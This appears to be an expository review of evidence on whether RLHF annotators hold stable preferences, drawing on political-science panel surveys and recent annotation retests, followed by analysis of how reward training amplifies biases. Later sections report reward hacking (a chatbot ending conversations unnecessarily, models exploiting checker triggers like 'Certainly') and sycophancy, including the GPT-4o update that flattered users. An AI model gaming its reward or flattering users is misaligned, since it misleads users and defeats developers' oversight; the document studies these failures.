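Correcting a false belief is easier to defend. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's choices between clips depend on how capable they think the AI agent is, and that priming those beliefs could shift the choices. A short road along a cliff may be best for an agent that drives well, while a clumsy agent should take the longer, safer road. If the cliff road is worth 10 when the agent succeeds and −10 when it fails, and the safe road is worth 0, the cliff road is better only if the agent succeeds more than half the time.

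Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should generally judge by what the agent will be able to do after training, rather than assume that it will act perfectly. An annotator who recommends the cliff road for a skilled agent and the safe road for a clumsy one has a stable preference for arriving safely. A consistency test that treated the agent's skill as irrelevant would count this annotator as inconsistent. If the developer then trained annotators to ignore the agent's skill, their answers would become more consistent, but a clumsy agent trained on those answers might drive off the cliff.

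## Evidence on whether respondents hold stable preferences

Most of these positions depend on how many respondents would give the same answer if asked again, and on why the others would not. Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s, using surveys that interview the same people more than once. Researchers have only recently begun to run similar tests on annotators.

### Converse's panel

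*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) reports on a panel of American voters who answered the same policy questions three times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if they had answered by coin flip. Converse had no such panel of politicians, but estimated from their recorded votes that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

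Party loyalty was far more stable than opinion on any policy. Answers were least stable on whether government or private enterprise should provide things like housing and electrical power. Converse suspected that many people had never thought about this before the interview and would not think about it again until the next one.

People's answers in the third interview agreed with their answers from four years earlier as closely as with those from two years earlier. If they had been changing their minds gradually, the agreement should have been weaker over four years. Converse explained this with a "black and white" model, in which some people have fixed opinions and everyone else answers at random each time. The model fitted the answers about private enterprise almost perfectly. It fitted the answers to the other questions slightly less well, which Converse attributed to a small third group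 who had really changed their minds.

In the running example's notation, b is one half for the second group, so q is 0.7 if 13 people in 20 answer the same way twice. Converse estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on the question about private enterprise.

Converse anticipated the objection that the questions were badly written. On this model, the same question is perfectly reliable for one group and useless for another, so the wording alone can't explain the unstable answers. Converse also found that people who had brought up a controversy themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers about it, approaching the stability of party loyalty.

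Different people held these firm opinions on different issues. Someone with firm views on race might have none on foreign aid, and none of the eight issues Converse examined had a clear majority with real opinions. If annotators are similar, a developer can't solve the problem by removing the people who lack preferences, because most people will lack them on some questions and have them on others.

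### Empty answers or vague questions?

*Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (Achen, 1975) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing nearly all the inconsistency in answers that earlier research had found to error caused by vague questions and response categories. It treated each answer as a true attitude plus this error, and estimated the size of the error.

A simple version of the correction shows how the two could disagree so sharply. If errors are independent, the correlation between two interviews equals the reliability of the question times the correlation between people's true attitudes at the two times. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.4 after two years and still 0.4 after four. If true attitudes had drifted, the correlation would be lower after four years. It isn't, so the calculation implies that true attitudes did not change at all and that the question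 has a reliability of 0.4. Converse inferred from the same pattern that a large group of respondents had no opinions.

Three interviews may not be enough to tell the two accounts apart. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question several times and opinion is evenly split. The table shows the expected number of people with each pattern of answers.

| Population | Same answer three times | Each of the six mixed sequences | Same answer four times |
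|---|---|---|---|
| 20 have fixed opinions and 80 flip coins | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| All 100 have an opinion and report it about 72% of the time | 40 | 10 | 28 |

The two populations produce identical results over three interviews, so a perfect fit for the first model does not rule out the second. They first differ at the fourth interview, by two people in a hundred, and detecting so small a difference takes a large sample. In 2001, Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi published analyses of a four-wave panel, and the results favoured Converse's side of the argument.

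The difference may not matter for a majority vote, because unbiased errors of either kind cancel in a large group. It matters a lot for a personalised reward model. A developer who asks each person the same question often enough will find an opinion to learn from everyone in the second population, but not from the 80 people in the first who have none.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) proposes a third account, in which people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone with seven considerations in favour of a policy and three against, who answers from the first that comes to mind, would support it 70% of the time. Repeating the question would produce almost the same results as in the table's second row.

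Unlike Achen's account, Zaller and Feldman's predicts that responses shift systematically with context. If an earlier question reminds people of the policy's cost, the predicted shift is towards opposition, whereas purely random errors would not favour either side. The vote then depends partly on what the questionnaire brought to mind, and the resulting bias does not cancel out.

Zaller and Feldman also point out that two interviews aren't enough to distinguish a real change of attitude from random fluctuation. The same limitation applies to most retests of annotators, which have only two rounds.

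### Averaging over many questions

Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder defended Achen's side in 2008 by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same subject, which tends to cancel the errors specific to each question. The averaged scores were much more stable over time than single answers. The three researchers concluded that most people have stable opinions, at least about broad areas such as economic policy.

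This shows that many people have a general leaning, but someone can have a stable leaning and still have no opinion on a particular question. An annotator may usually like short replies, for example, but have no preference between the two being compared. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, add that averaging reduces random noise whatever its source, so we can't tell from a rise in stability whether the noise came from the questions or the opinions.

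Freeder and colleagues looked for a group in which the two explanations make different predictions. If vague questions cause the instability, well-informed people should be nearly as unstable as everyone else. Earlier studies had used general political knowledge to measure how well informed people were, and found mixed results. Freeder and colleagues instead used surveys that had asked people where the parties or candidates stood on the same issues, and counted people as knowing this only if they answered correctly in both interviews.

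In a panel survey from 1972 to 1976, Americans answered questions about taxes on the rich, guaranteed jobs, health insurance and aid to minorities. Averaging the four answers raised the correlation between interviews from 0.43 for a single question to 0.61. The correlation was 0.88 among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues and 0.36 among people who got all four wrong. Averages over six American and British comparisons were similar, at 0.82 and 0.34. Freeder and colleagues estimate that only 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many policy issues.

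The same person was also more likely to stay on one side of an issue if they knew where the parties stood on it than if they didn't, so a general tendency to answer carelessly can't explain the gap.

This is strong evidence against the idea that vague questions affect everyone equally. It is weaker evidence against the idea that questions are vague mainly to people who don't follow politics, because for those people a badly understood question is hard to tell apart from a missing opinion. A stable answer also doesn't prove that someone has an opinion of their own. Freeder and colleagues found stable views mainly among people who agreed with their party, and they accept that some respondents may make up an answer from the party's position. An annotator who remembers the company's guidelines could be stable in the same way.

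### Identical replies with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues argue most directly that annotators have the same problem. Some of their evidence comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people talked to chatbots on topics of their choice and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a single annotator's scores for the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, differed by at least 15 points. The average difference was 35 points. They classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

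These 44 cases can't show how common instability is, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. They began with 136 pairs of scores at least 15 points apart and removed those in which the prompt, the reply or the model differed. To estimate a rate, we would also need the number of identical replies that received similar scores, which they do not report.

The percentages for each type are also less informative than they appear. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 involving subjective questions, values or creative tasks were. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that their categories capture something real, but a strong association was almost guaranteed because they had sorted the cases largely by content.

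Some of these cases are also probably not retests. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, the annotator sees two replies sampled from the same model and scores them together. For a prompt such as "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", the model could easily produce the same reply twice. An annotator who scored the copies 100 and 50 may therefore have been looking at both at once. That would still be odd, but it would be evidence about how people use two sliders, not about whether their preferences last. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues print include a score of exactly 50, which is what an untouched slider would record if it started in the middle. Kirk and colleagues themselves warn that the scale adds noise because it takes more thought than a simple choice.

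The figures for PRISM as a whole are also a problem, because Ghafouri and colleagues give two very different counts of similar pairs using the same threshold for prompt similarity.

| Count in the paper | Similar pairs | At least 15 points apart | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 683 | 136 | 20% |
| Robustness check | 43,933 | 24,138 | 55% |

The larger count probably consists mostly of different replies to the same prompt. PRISM participants usually scored two to four replies at a time to show which were better. The share of inconsistent pairs also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. If this share measured unstable preferences, we would expect it to fall as the prompts became more alike.

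Even in the smaller count, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that the typical PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores to 56% of the similar prompts they rated. That is close to the rate in the larger count, so it too may mostly reflect differences between replies.

### Reworded requests

The second dataset, *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), allows a cleaner comparison. It asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of the 281 comparisons, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were more than 30 points apart.

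| Pair of prompts | More than 30 points apart | Average rating, first version | Average rating, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

For the app, individual ratings changed a lot, but the changes cancelled out and the average barely moved, as Page and Shapiro would predict. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points. One version asks how to increase reactivity quickly while "ignoring alarms", and the other asks for a plan to maximise power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Perhaps the second sounds more like ordinary engineering to a lay reader. A larger group of the same kind of annotators would show the same difference in averages.

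Careless clicking can explain only part of this. Two random clicks on a 100-point scale land more than 30 points apart 49% of the time. If a fixed group of annotators had clicked at random throughout, they would have done so on the Goldman Sachs pair too. Only 5% of ratings on that pair were that far apart, so the group could make up at most about a tenth of the sample and would account for about 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor pair. The rest must depend on the question, as Converse found with voters.

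The shift in ratings could still come from real differences between the prompts. One version of the app question specifies that the researcher will not exploit the weaknesses, and the other asks for "detailed steps". Someone might reasonably find the second version more dangerous. PluriHarms also has no exact repeats, so we don't know how much the same people's ratings would have shifted with identical wording.

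Ghafouri and colleagues also examined four pairs in which one prompt seemed clearly more harmful. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated that prompt more than 15 points lower than the other. One person gave 100 to a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those two ratings are hard to defend together, though a single researcher decided which prompt in each pair was worse.

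A follow-up survey with 15 participants adds little evidence. About two of them changed their answers by 15 points or more after a change in wording, which is hard to reconcile with the reported average shift of 17.7 points.

### Who counts as inconsistent?

The finding that consistent annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher than the rest uses a different measure of consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as child harm and privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected for a random set of prompts that the person had rated. They treat a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

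But Li and colleagues designed the prompts to vary in how harmful they were. They had a language model write 11 versions of each request, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, then selected prompts from across that range. An annotator who notices the differences should rate prompts on the same theme differently. Here are two imaginary annotators, each rating a mild and a severe prompt on two themes.

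| Annotator | Child safety, mild | Child safety, severe | Privacy, mild | Privacy, severe | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges each request | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 1.5 |
| Judges by topic | 80 | 90 | 20 | 30 | 0.04 |

The first annotator clearly distinguishes mild requests from severe ones but is scored as highly inconsistent. The second gives a mild question 80 because it mentions children, and is scored as highly consistent. If many of the "consistent" annotators in PluriHarms react to alarming topics in this way, that alone could raise their average ratings.

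The data would allow a direct check of whether the inconsistent annotators lack preferences. Li and colleagues recorded the level of harm each prompt was meant to have, and these levels correlated at 0.59 with people's ratings. If the inconsistent annotators lack preferences, their ratings should follow the intended levels less closely than other people's. If their ratings follow the levels at least as closely, the ratio is measuring discernment.

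Ghafouri and colleagues also report that annotators' backgrounds and personalities predicted almost none of the differences in the ratio, and that it varied more between themes than between people. The variation between themes resembles Converse's finding that people have real opinions on some issues and not others, but it could also arise because some themes happened to contain a wider range of prompts.

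Excluding inconsistent annotators appears to change fewer harm verdicts than the reported 18.6%. According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), while using only the less consistent half changed 11 (7%). The reported figure matches the sum of the two, 28 out of 150. Some verdicts also seem to change whichever half is kept.

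None of this shows that annotators' preferences are stable. Several people gave pairs of ratings that are very hard to explain as preferences, and the reactor prompts suggest that wording can shift a whole group's ratings. But we cannot tell from the two datasets how common non-attitudes are, and they provide only weak evidence that people who have them lean towards permissiveness.

### Asking annotators again

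Planned retests are more informative, because the researchers decide in advance which items to repeat. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the retest closest to ordinary reward modelling, in a study of whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

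| First answer | Favoured the same reply again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

If we ignore ties, we would see 68% agreement if 64% of the answers were coin flips and the rest were firm, or if every answer came from a real preference that the participant reported correctly 80% of the time. Some of the 24 changes were probably not reversals, because participants could also choose "about the same", and moving to that option counted as a change.

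The estimate is rough because it comes from only ten people. Even if all 75 answers were independent, the plausible range would be about 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless tested their reward model only on the 291 comparisons in which someone had called a reply much better. They had also chosen pairs of replies that differed substantially, so typical pairs might produce even less agreement.

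Much larger retests exist for moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In their second study, they recruited 82 people for up to ten sessions over two weeks and showed them the same six pairs of patients twice in each session, with the positions shuffled. People departed from their own usual answer no more than 1% of the time on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on the three controversial pairs.

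The same people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs, so carelessness can't explain much of the difference. Misclicks can't explain much of it either, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials.

A rate of 12% to 14% is less low than it sounds, because the "usual answer" is whichever one a person gave more often. Even someone who answered by flipping a coin 20 times would depart from their usual answer only about 41% of the time. If everyone else were perfectly stable, roughly a third of participants would have to be flipping coins to produce the observed rate.

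Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the design on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*, with 404 people who completed between three and five sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They did so least when seven of the patients' eight characteristics favoured the same patient, and more when the characteristics conflicted. Someone guessing at random would depart from their usual answer 34% to 38% of the time over six to ten repetitions, so the highest rates are more than half of what guessing would produce. More than 800 other people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions, and they may have been less careful.

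Respondents who change their answers on close cases may still have preferences. Someone who thinks two patients have almost equal claims might choose one on Monday and the other on Thursday, and would consider either choice nearly as good as the other. The Bradley-Terry model predicts such reversals when two scores are close.

Keswani and colleagues also found signs of real change. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and the models differed more the further apart the sessions were. Neither the random answers Converse described nor the stable attitudes Achen described would produce that pattern. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics over time, while others seemed to vary at random. Practice may have helped the first group work out what mattered to them, or it may have taught them a shortcut. A developer would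 want to keep the later answers if practice helped and the earlier ones if it taught a shortcut, but the choices alone don't show which happened.

Annotators can be much more stable when they are asked to judge a specific attribute. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. All of the repeat ratings were within one point of the originals, while random answers would have been that close only 52% of the time. But different annotators agreed only modestly about overall similarity, perhaps because each had a settled but different idea of what makes two texts alike.

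Rewording instructions can have a small effect too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports human agreement of 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when ten annotators rated items under differently phrased instructions. It also cites an earlier study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the tasks were the same.

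In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored sections of 50 research papers twice, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.89. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the same task and was more consistent, at 0.95. The researchers warn that this consistency does not make the model more accurate, because it may repeat the same bias every time.

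## How reward training treats biased responses, and whether good results justify it

Developers can concede that nobody knows how many annotators hold stable preferences and still defend reward modelling by its results. People likewise took aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. On this pragmatic view, a reward model is a tool for predicting which replies people will choose. The tool works if training on its predictions produces a language model that people find more useful, whether or not the annotators' preferences were stable.

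### Evidence of benefit

Some of the best-known evidence comes from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred replies from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Part of the gain came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model learned to imitate replies that people had written. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test about common misconceptions. This second result is harder to dismiss because the test's answer key does not depend on what annotators like.

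*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a reward model that predicts whether a user will react to a reply with "Love". Users of a live chatbot got one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Giving the reward model a moderate weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a large weight raised it by 28%. But the version with the large weight also began ending conversations unnecessarily. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in ways its developers did not want.

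Defenders can add that a developer who refuses to use noisy comparisons has to write rules by hand or let another AI system do the judging, and both methods also produce errors. On this view, the important question is whether training can tolerate the errors in human responses.

### How much random error training tolerates

Reward training can produce a usable model even when half the labels are random, much as the cancelling argument predicts. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some of the labels in a training set with random ones and scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies in which the designers have marked one as better. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them replaced and 75.7% with half replaced. With all of them replaced, it was 53.2%, close to the 50% that guessing would give.

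*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 simulated comparisons, about a third of which had labels that differed from the noiseless ones. The results still followed the scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts, though slightly less closely than with noiseless labels. The paper suggests that more samples are needed before the noise averages out.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports less reassuring results. The study reversed labels instead of randomising them, and the accuracy of every standard method fell sharply as the share of reversed labels grew. Reversing a label does twice as much damage as randomising it, because randomising leaves the label unchanged half the time. The chance of a reversal also depended on the replies, so the errors were not spread evenly across pairs.

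Noise in real datasets is hard to measure because any estimate needs a standard for the correct label, and a record of people's choices does not contain one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels are noisy in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, but under 4% in HelpSteer, which also has human labels. Some of the apparent noise in HH-RLHF may come from mixing judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

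In simulated robotics, researchers know the true reward, so they can check human labels against it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found that labels contradicted the true reward 55% of the time in one dataset for a pen-handling task and 60% in another. The annotators may not have been careless, because they may have judged the decisions a clip showed instead of the points it earned, as in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' driving game.

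### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

An error that affects one ballot in a hundred can move the result of a vote by about one percentage point. An equally rare error can have a much larger effect in training, because the language model keeps writing new replies and learns to write more of the kind that score well.

Researchers have studied this most closely on tasks where a program checks the answers, since they can then control exactly when the checker errs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. If a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability f and rejects right ones at random with probability m, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

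J = 1 − f − m

In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which makes J = 0.2. A model from the Qwen family still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when trained with correct rewards. Tolerance for reversed rewards varies, however, and a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30%.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random and systematic checker errors when training models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct checker, accuracy reached about 86%.

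| Error added to the checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Makes random mistakes | Learning slowed, but final accuracy was similar |
| Rejects correct answers written in one format | The model dropped the format and then learned normally |
| Accepts any reply containing "Certainly" | The model began its replies with the word and stopped improving at about 64% |
| Accepts any reply containing "python" | The model wrote Python-like code with made-up outputs, and accuracy fell to almost zero |

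Once every reply containing "Certainly" earned full marks, better arithmetic could not raise the model's score. With "python", the habit that earned the marks also made the model get its sums wrong. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can occur even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so measuring the error rate before training may give a developer little warning.

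These percentages do not apply to reward models fitted to human comparisons, which give graded scores and are often used on questions with no answer key. But annotators' shared biases can act as triggers in the same way.

### How a bias towards agreement enters the reward

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training on human comparisons increases sycophancy.

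Suppose a user states a false belief. Let A = 1 if a reply endorses the belief and A = 0 if it corrects it. As before, training in the ideal case multiplies each reply's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is its score. Shapira and colleagues show that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

The covariance and the average are over the replies the model would have given before training. Training makes agreement more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that replies that agree tend to get larger multipliers than replies that correct.

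When β is small, the condition is simpler. If a is the starting rate of agreement, then

change ≈ β × a(1 − a) × (average score of agreeing replies − average score of correcting replies)

The direction of the change now depends only on the gap between the two average scores. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to *mixed pairs*, in which annotators compare a reply that agrees with one that corrects. Their measure of bias is

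B = average over mixed pairs of log(share choosing agreement / share choosing correction)

If the Bradley-Terry model fits the annotators' choices exactly, B equals the gap in average scores. If it fits only approximately, a large enough B still guarantees a positive gap. For instance, if all the shares lie between 10% and 90%, B = 0.2 is enough when the model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by an average of one percentage point, but not two.

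B can have the opposite sign from the one a simple count of choices suggests. Suppose that 10% of agreeing replies are offensively fawning, and that annotators choose these over any correction only 1% of the time but choose the other agreeing replies 60% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correction. Yet B is about −0.09, because the fawning replies score far below the corrections while the other agreeing replies score only slightly above them. Very weak training therefore makes agreement slightly less common. With β = 1, however, agreement rises from 20% to 25% of replies, because training almost eliminates the fawning replies and the remaining agreeing replies score higher than the corrections.

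### A slight bias under stronger training

A simpler example shows how much optimisation can magnify a bias. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing reply in 55% of mixed pairs, and replies do not differ in any other way that matters. The reward model then scores agreement log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 points above correction. Each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 0.55/0.45 ≈ 1.22.

| β | Agreement, if it starts at 20% | Agreement, if it starts at 1% |
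|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% |
| 1 | 23% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 93% | 36% |

Shapira and colleagues examine reward models at values of β from 1 to 100, so the table does not depend on an extreme setting. They point out that training has little agreement to amplify when the base model is confident of the facts. The last column shows that this protection weakens as training gets stronger.

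Annotators with no preference could produce the whole bias. If half the annotators have no preference and choose the more agreeable reply 70% of the time, while the other half prefer correction by 60 to 40, agreement wins 55% of the comparisons. Training with β = 20 then produces a model that endorses the false belief 93% of the time, although most annotators who have a preference want it corrected. If those with no preference had chosen at random, correction would have won 55% of the comparisons and training would have made agreement less common.

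Some developers instead generate N replies and use the reward model to pick the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. In this example every agreeing reply outscores every correction, so the selected reply agrees unless all N are corrections. If 20% of generated replies agree, the selected reply agrees 59% of the time with N = 4 and 89% with N = 10. These figures would be the same if annotators had favoured agreement by only 51% to 49%, because only the order of the scores matters. Real replies differ in many other ways, which weakens the effect.

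Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that endorses a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising above its starting rate, and prove that the resulting model is as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the table's example, the penalty is 0.2 points, and agreement stays at 20% however strong the training is. Applying the penalty requires a way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the penalty in training, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

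They tested whether real reward models favour agreement. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

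On most of the prompts, truthful replies received the higher reward. The agreeing and correcting replies also came from different instructions, so an encouraging style may partly explain the reward models' scores. The experiments start from finished reward models and do not measure how annotators judged mixed pairs. They support the claim that optimisation follows the tilt in the reward, but the claim that annotators' bias produces that tilt rests on the theory and on an earlier finding that people tend to choose replies that match the user's views.

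### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI gave this explanation after the fact and did not report a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes made at the same time, including a change to how the model used its memory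 of past conversations.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a randomised test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage. It chose to launch because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when people rate replies to their own messages, as ChatGPT users do, because a person who writes a message containing a false belief is likely to hold that belief. They have not tested this.

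The episode is awkward for measurement theorists as well as for pragmatists. The thumbs-up ratings may have recorded sincere preferences, since many people like to be agreed with. If so, screening out non-attitudes would not have prevented the problem. OpenAI judged the update a failure against its published specification for how models should behave, which discourages sycophancy and did not come from the ratings. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the days after the launch, OpenAI promised to steer training explicitly away from sycophancy.

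### Annotators under strain

Annotators' working conditions could also bias their answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material may change what annotators reward, perhaps leading them to favour replies that offer intense, immediate emotional validation. This bias would not depend on whether a reply agrees with the user.

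In their model, an annotator's chance of choosing one reply over another depends on the annotator's state, and the reward model is fitted to the average over the states in the data. Suppose annotators choose an intensely consoling reply over a practical one 45% of the time when rested and 65% of the time when distressed. If half the labels come from distressed annotators, annotators choose the consoling reply in 55% of the comparisons, the same slight lead that agreement had in the table above.

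Independent changes in annotators' states would average out like other random errors, but a shift caused by lasting bad conditions would remain in the average, even if one annotator's state could not be predicted from another's.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer testable predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no evidence yet that the effect exists. Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label harmful material, and much less comes from people who compare chatbot replies. A developer could test for the effect by having annotators do both kinds of work in a random order and checking whether those who had just labelled harmful material favour different replies.

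### Penalising sycophancy in the reward

A standard reward model gives one number per reply, so developers cannot easily see what it rewards. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built reward models whose parts people can inspect. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into a rubric of 329 criteria and used 89 of them. Language models scored replies on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. The researchers set the weights by fitting the sum to rankings that language models had produced using the constitution as a guide.

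The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive for one of the three models tested, Google's Gemma 3 12B. It was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. A bias towards agreement can therefore enter a reward without any human annotators. With a rubric, the developers could see the positive weight and change its sign.

Gaebler and colleagues asked each trained model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user had said they liked it and once after the user had said they disliked it. Heavier penalties on sycophancy brought the two ratings closer together in all three models, though some difference remained even under strong penalties. The ratings also moved closer for arguments, although the training had used only poems and mathematical solutions.

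The rubric's sycophancy score compares a reply with new replies generated after removing the user's opinion from the prompt. This applies the earlier framing test to the language model instead of the annotator.

Gaebler and colleagues also corrupted some labels so that they favoured stereotypical job recommendations for men and women. Standard neural reward models passed much of this bias on to the trained model, but rubric-based ones passed on little. The rubric has a criterion for whether a response treats people differently because of their gender, but none for which gender benefits, so the fitted weights could not directly encode the stereotype.

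These experiments used a mild form of optimisation. For each prompt, Gaebler and colleagues picked the highest-scoring reply from a fixed set and trained the model to imitate it. The experiments do not show whether a model would behave as well if it generated its own replies during training, which would give it more opportunity to exploit errors in the scoring.

### Testing a reward model on labels like its own

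Developers often test a reward model by checking how well it predicts comparisons that they held back from training. The held-back labels come from the same kind of annotators answering the same kind of question, so they contain the same errors.

This does little harm when errors are random. Suppose annotators accidentally pick the worse reply in 20% of comparisons. A reward model that always picks the better reply will match 80% of the held-back labels, and no other model can be expected to match more.

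Now suppose the errors are systematic. In 20% of pairs the worse reply is longer, and annotators always choose it for that reason. The table compares two reward models, one of which has learned the same mistake.

| Reward model | Picks the better reply | Matches labels with random errors | Matches labels with the length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Shares the annotators' bias | 80% | 68% | 100% |

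The test ranks the two models correctly when errors are random, but gives the worse one a perfect score under the shared bias. The trial of Love reactions has a milder version of this problem, because it measured success by the signal the reward model had learned to predict. It shows that training increased those reactions, but not that users were better off.

Independent benchmarks help if they cover the bias in question. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examined 24 models with published RewardBench scores. Models with higher scores tended to be more accurate on labelled tests of safety, morality and ethics (rank correlation 0.80) and to avoid stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52) more strongly. For gender stereotypes the correlation was −0.37, which could be due to chance, so there was no sign that higher-scoring models were less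 biased on gender.

An overall bias score can hide such differences. Given a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a text, Skywork-8B, a leading reward model, favoured the anti-stereotypical one 49% of the time overall, which looks neutral. But the rate was 60% for religion, 57% for race, 42% for professions and 36% for gender.

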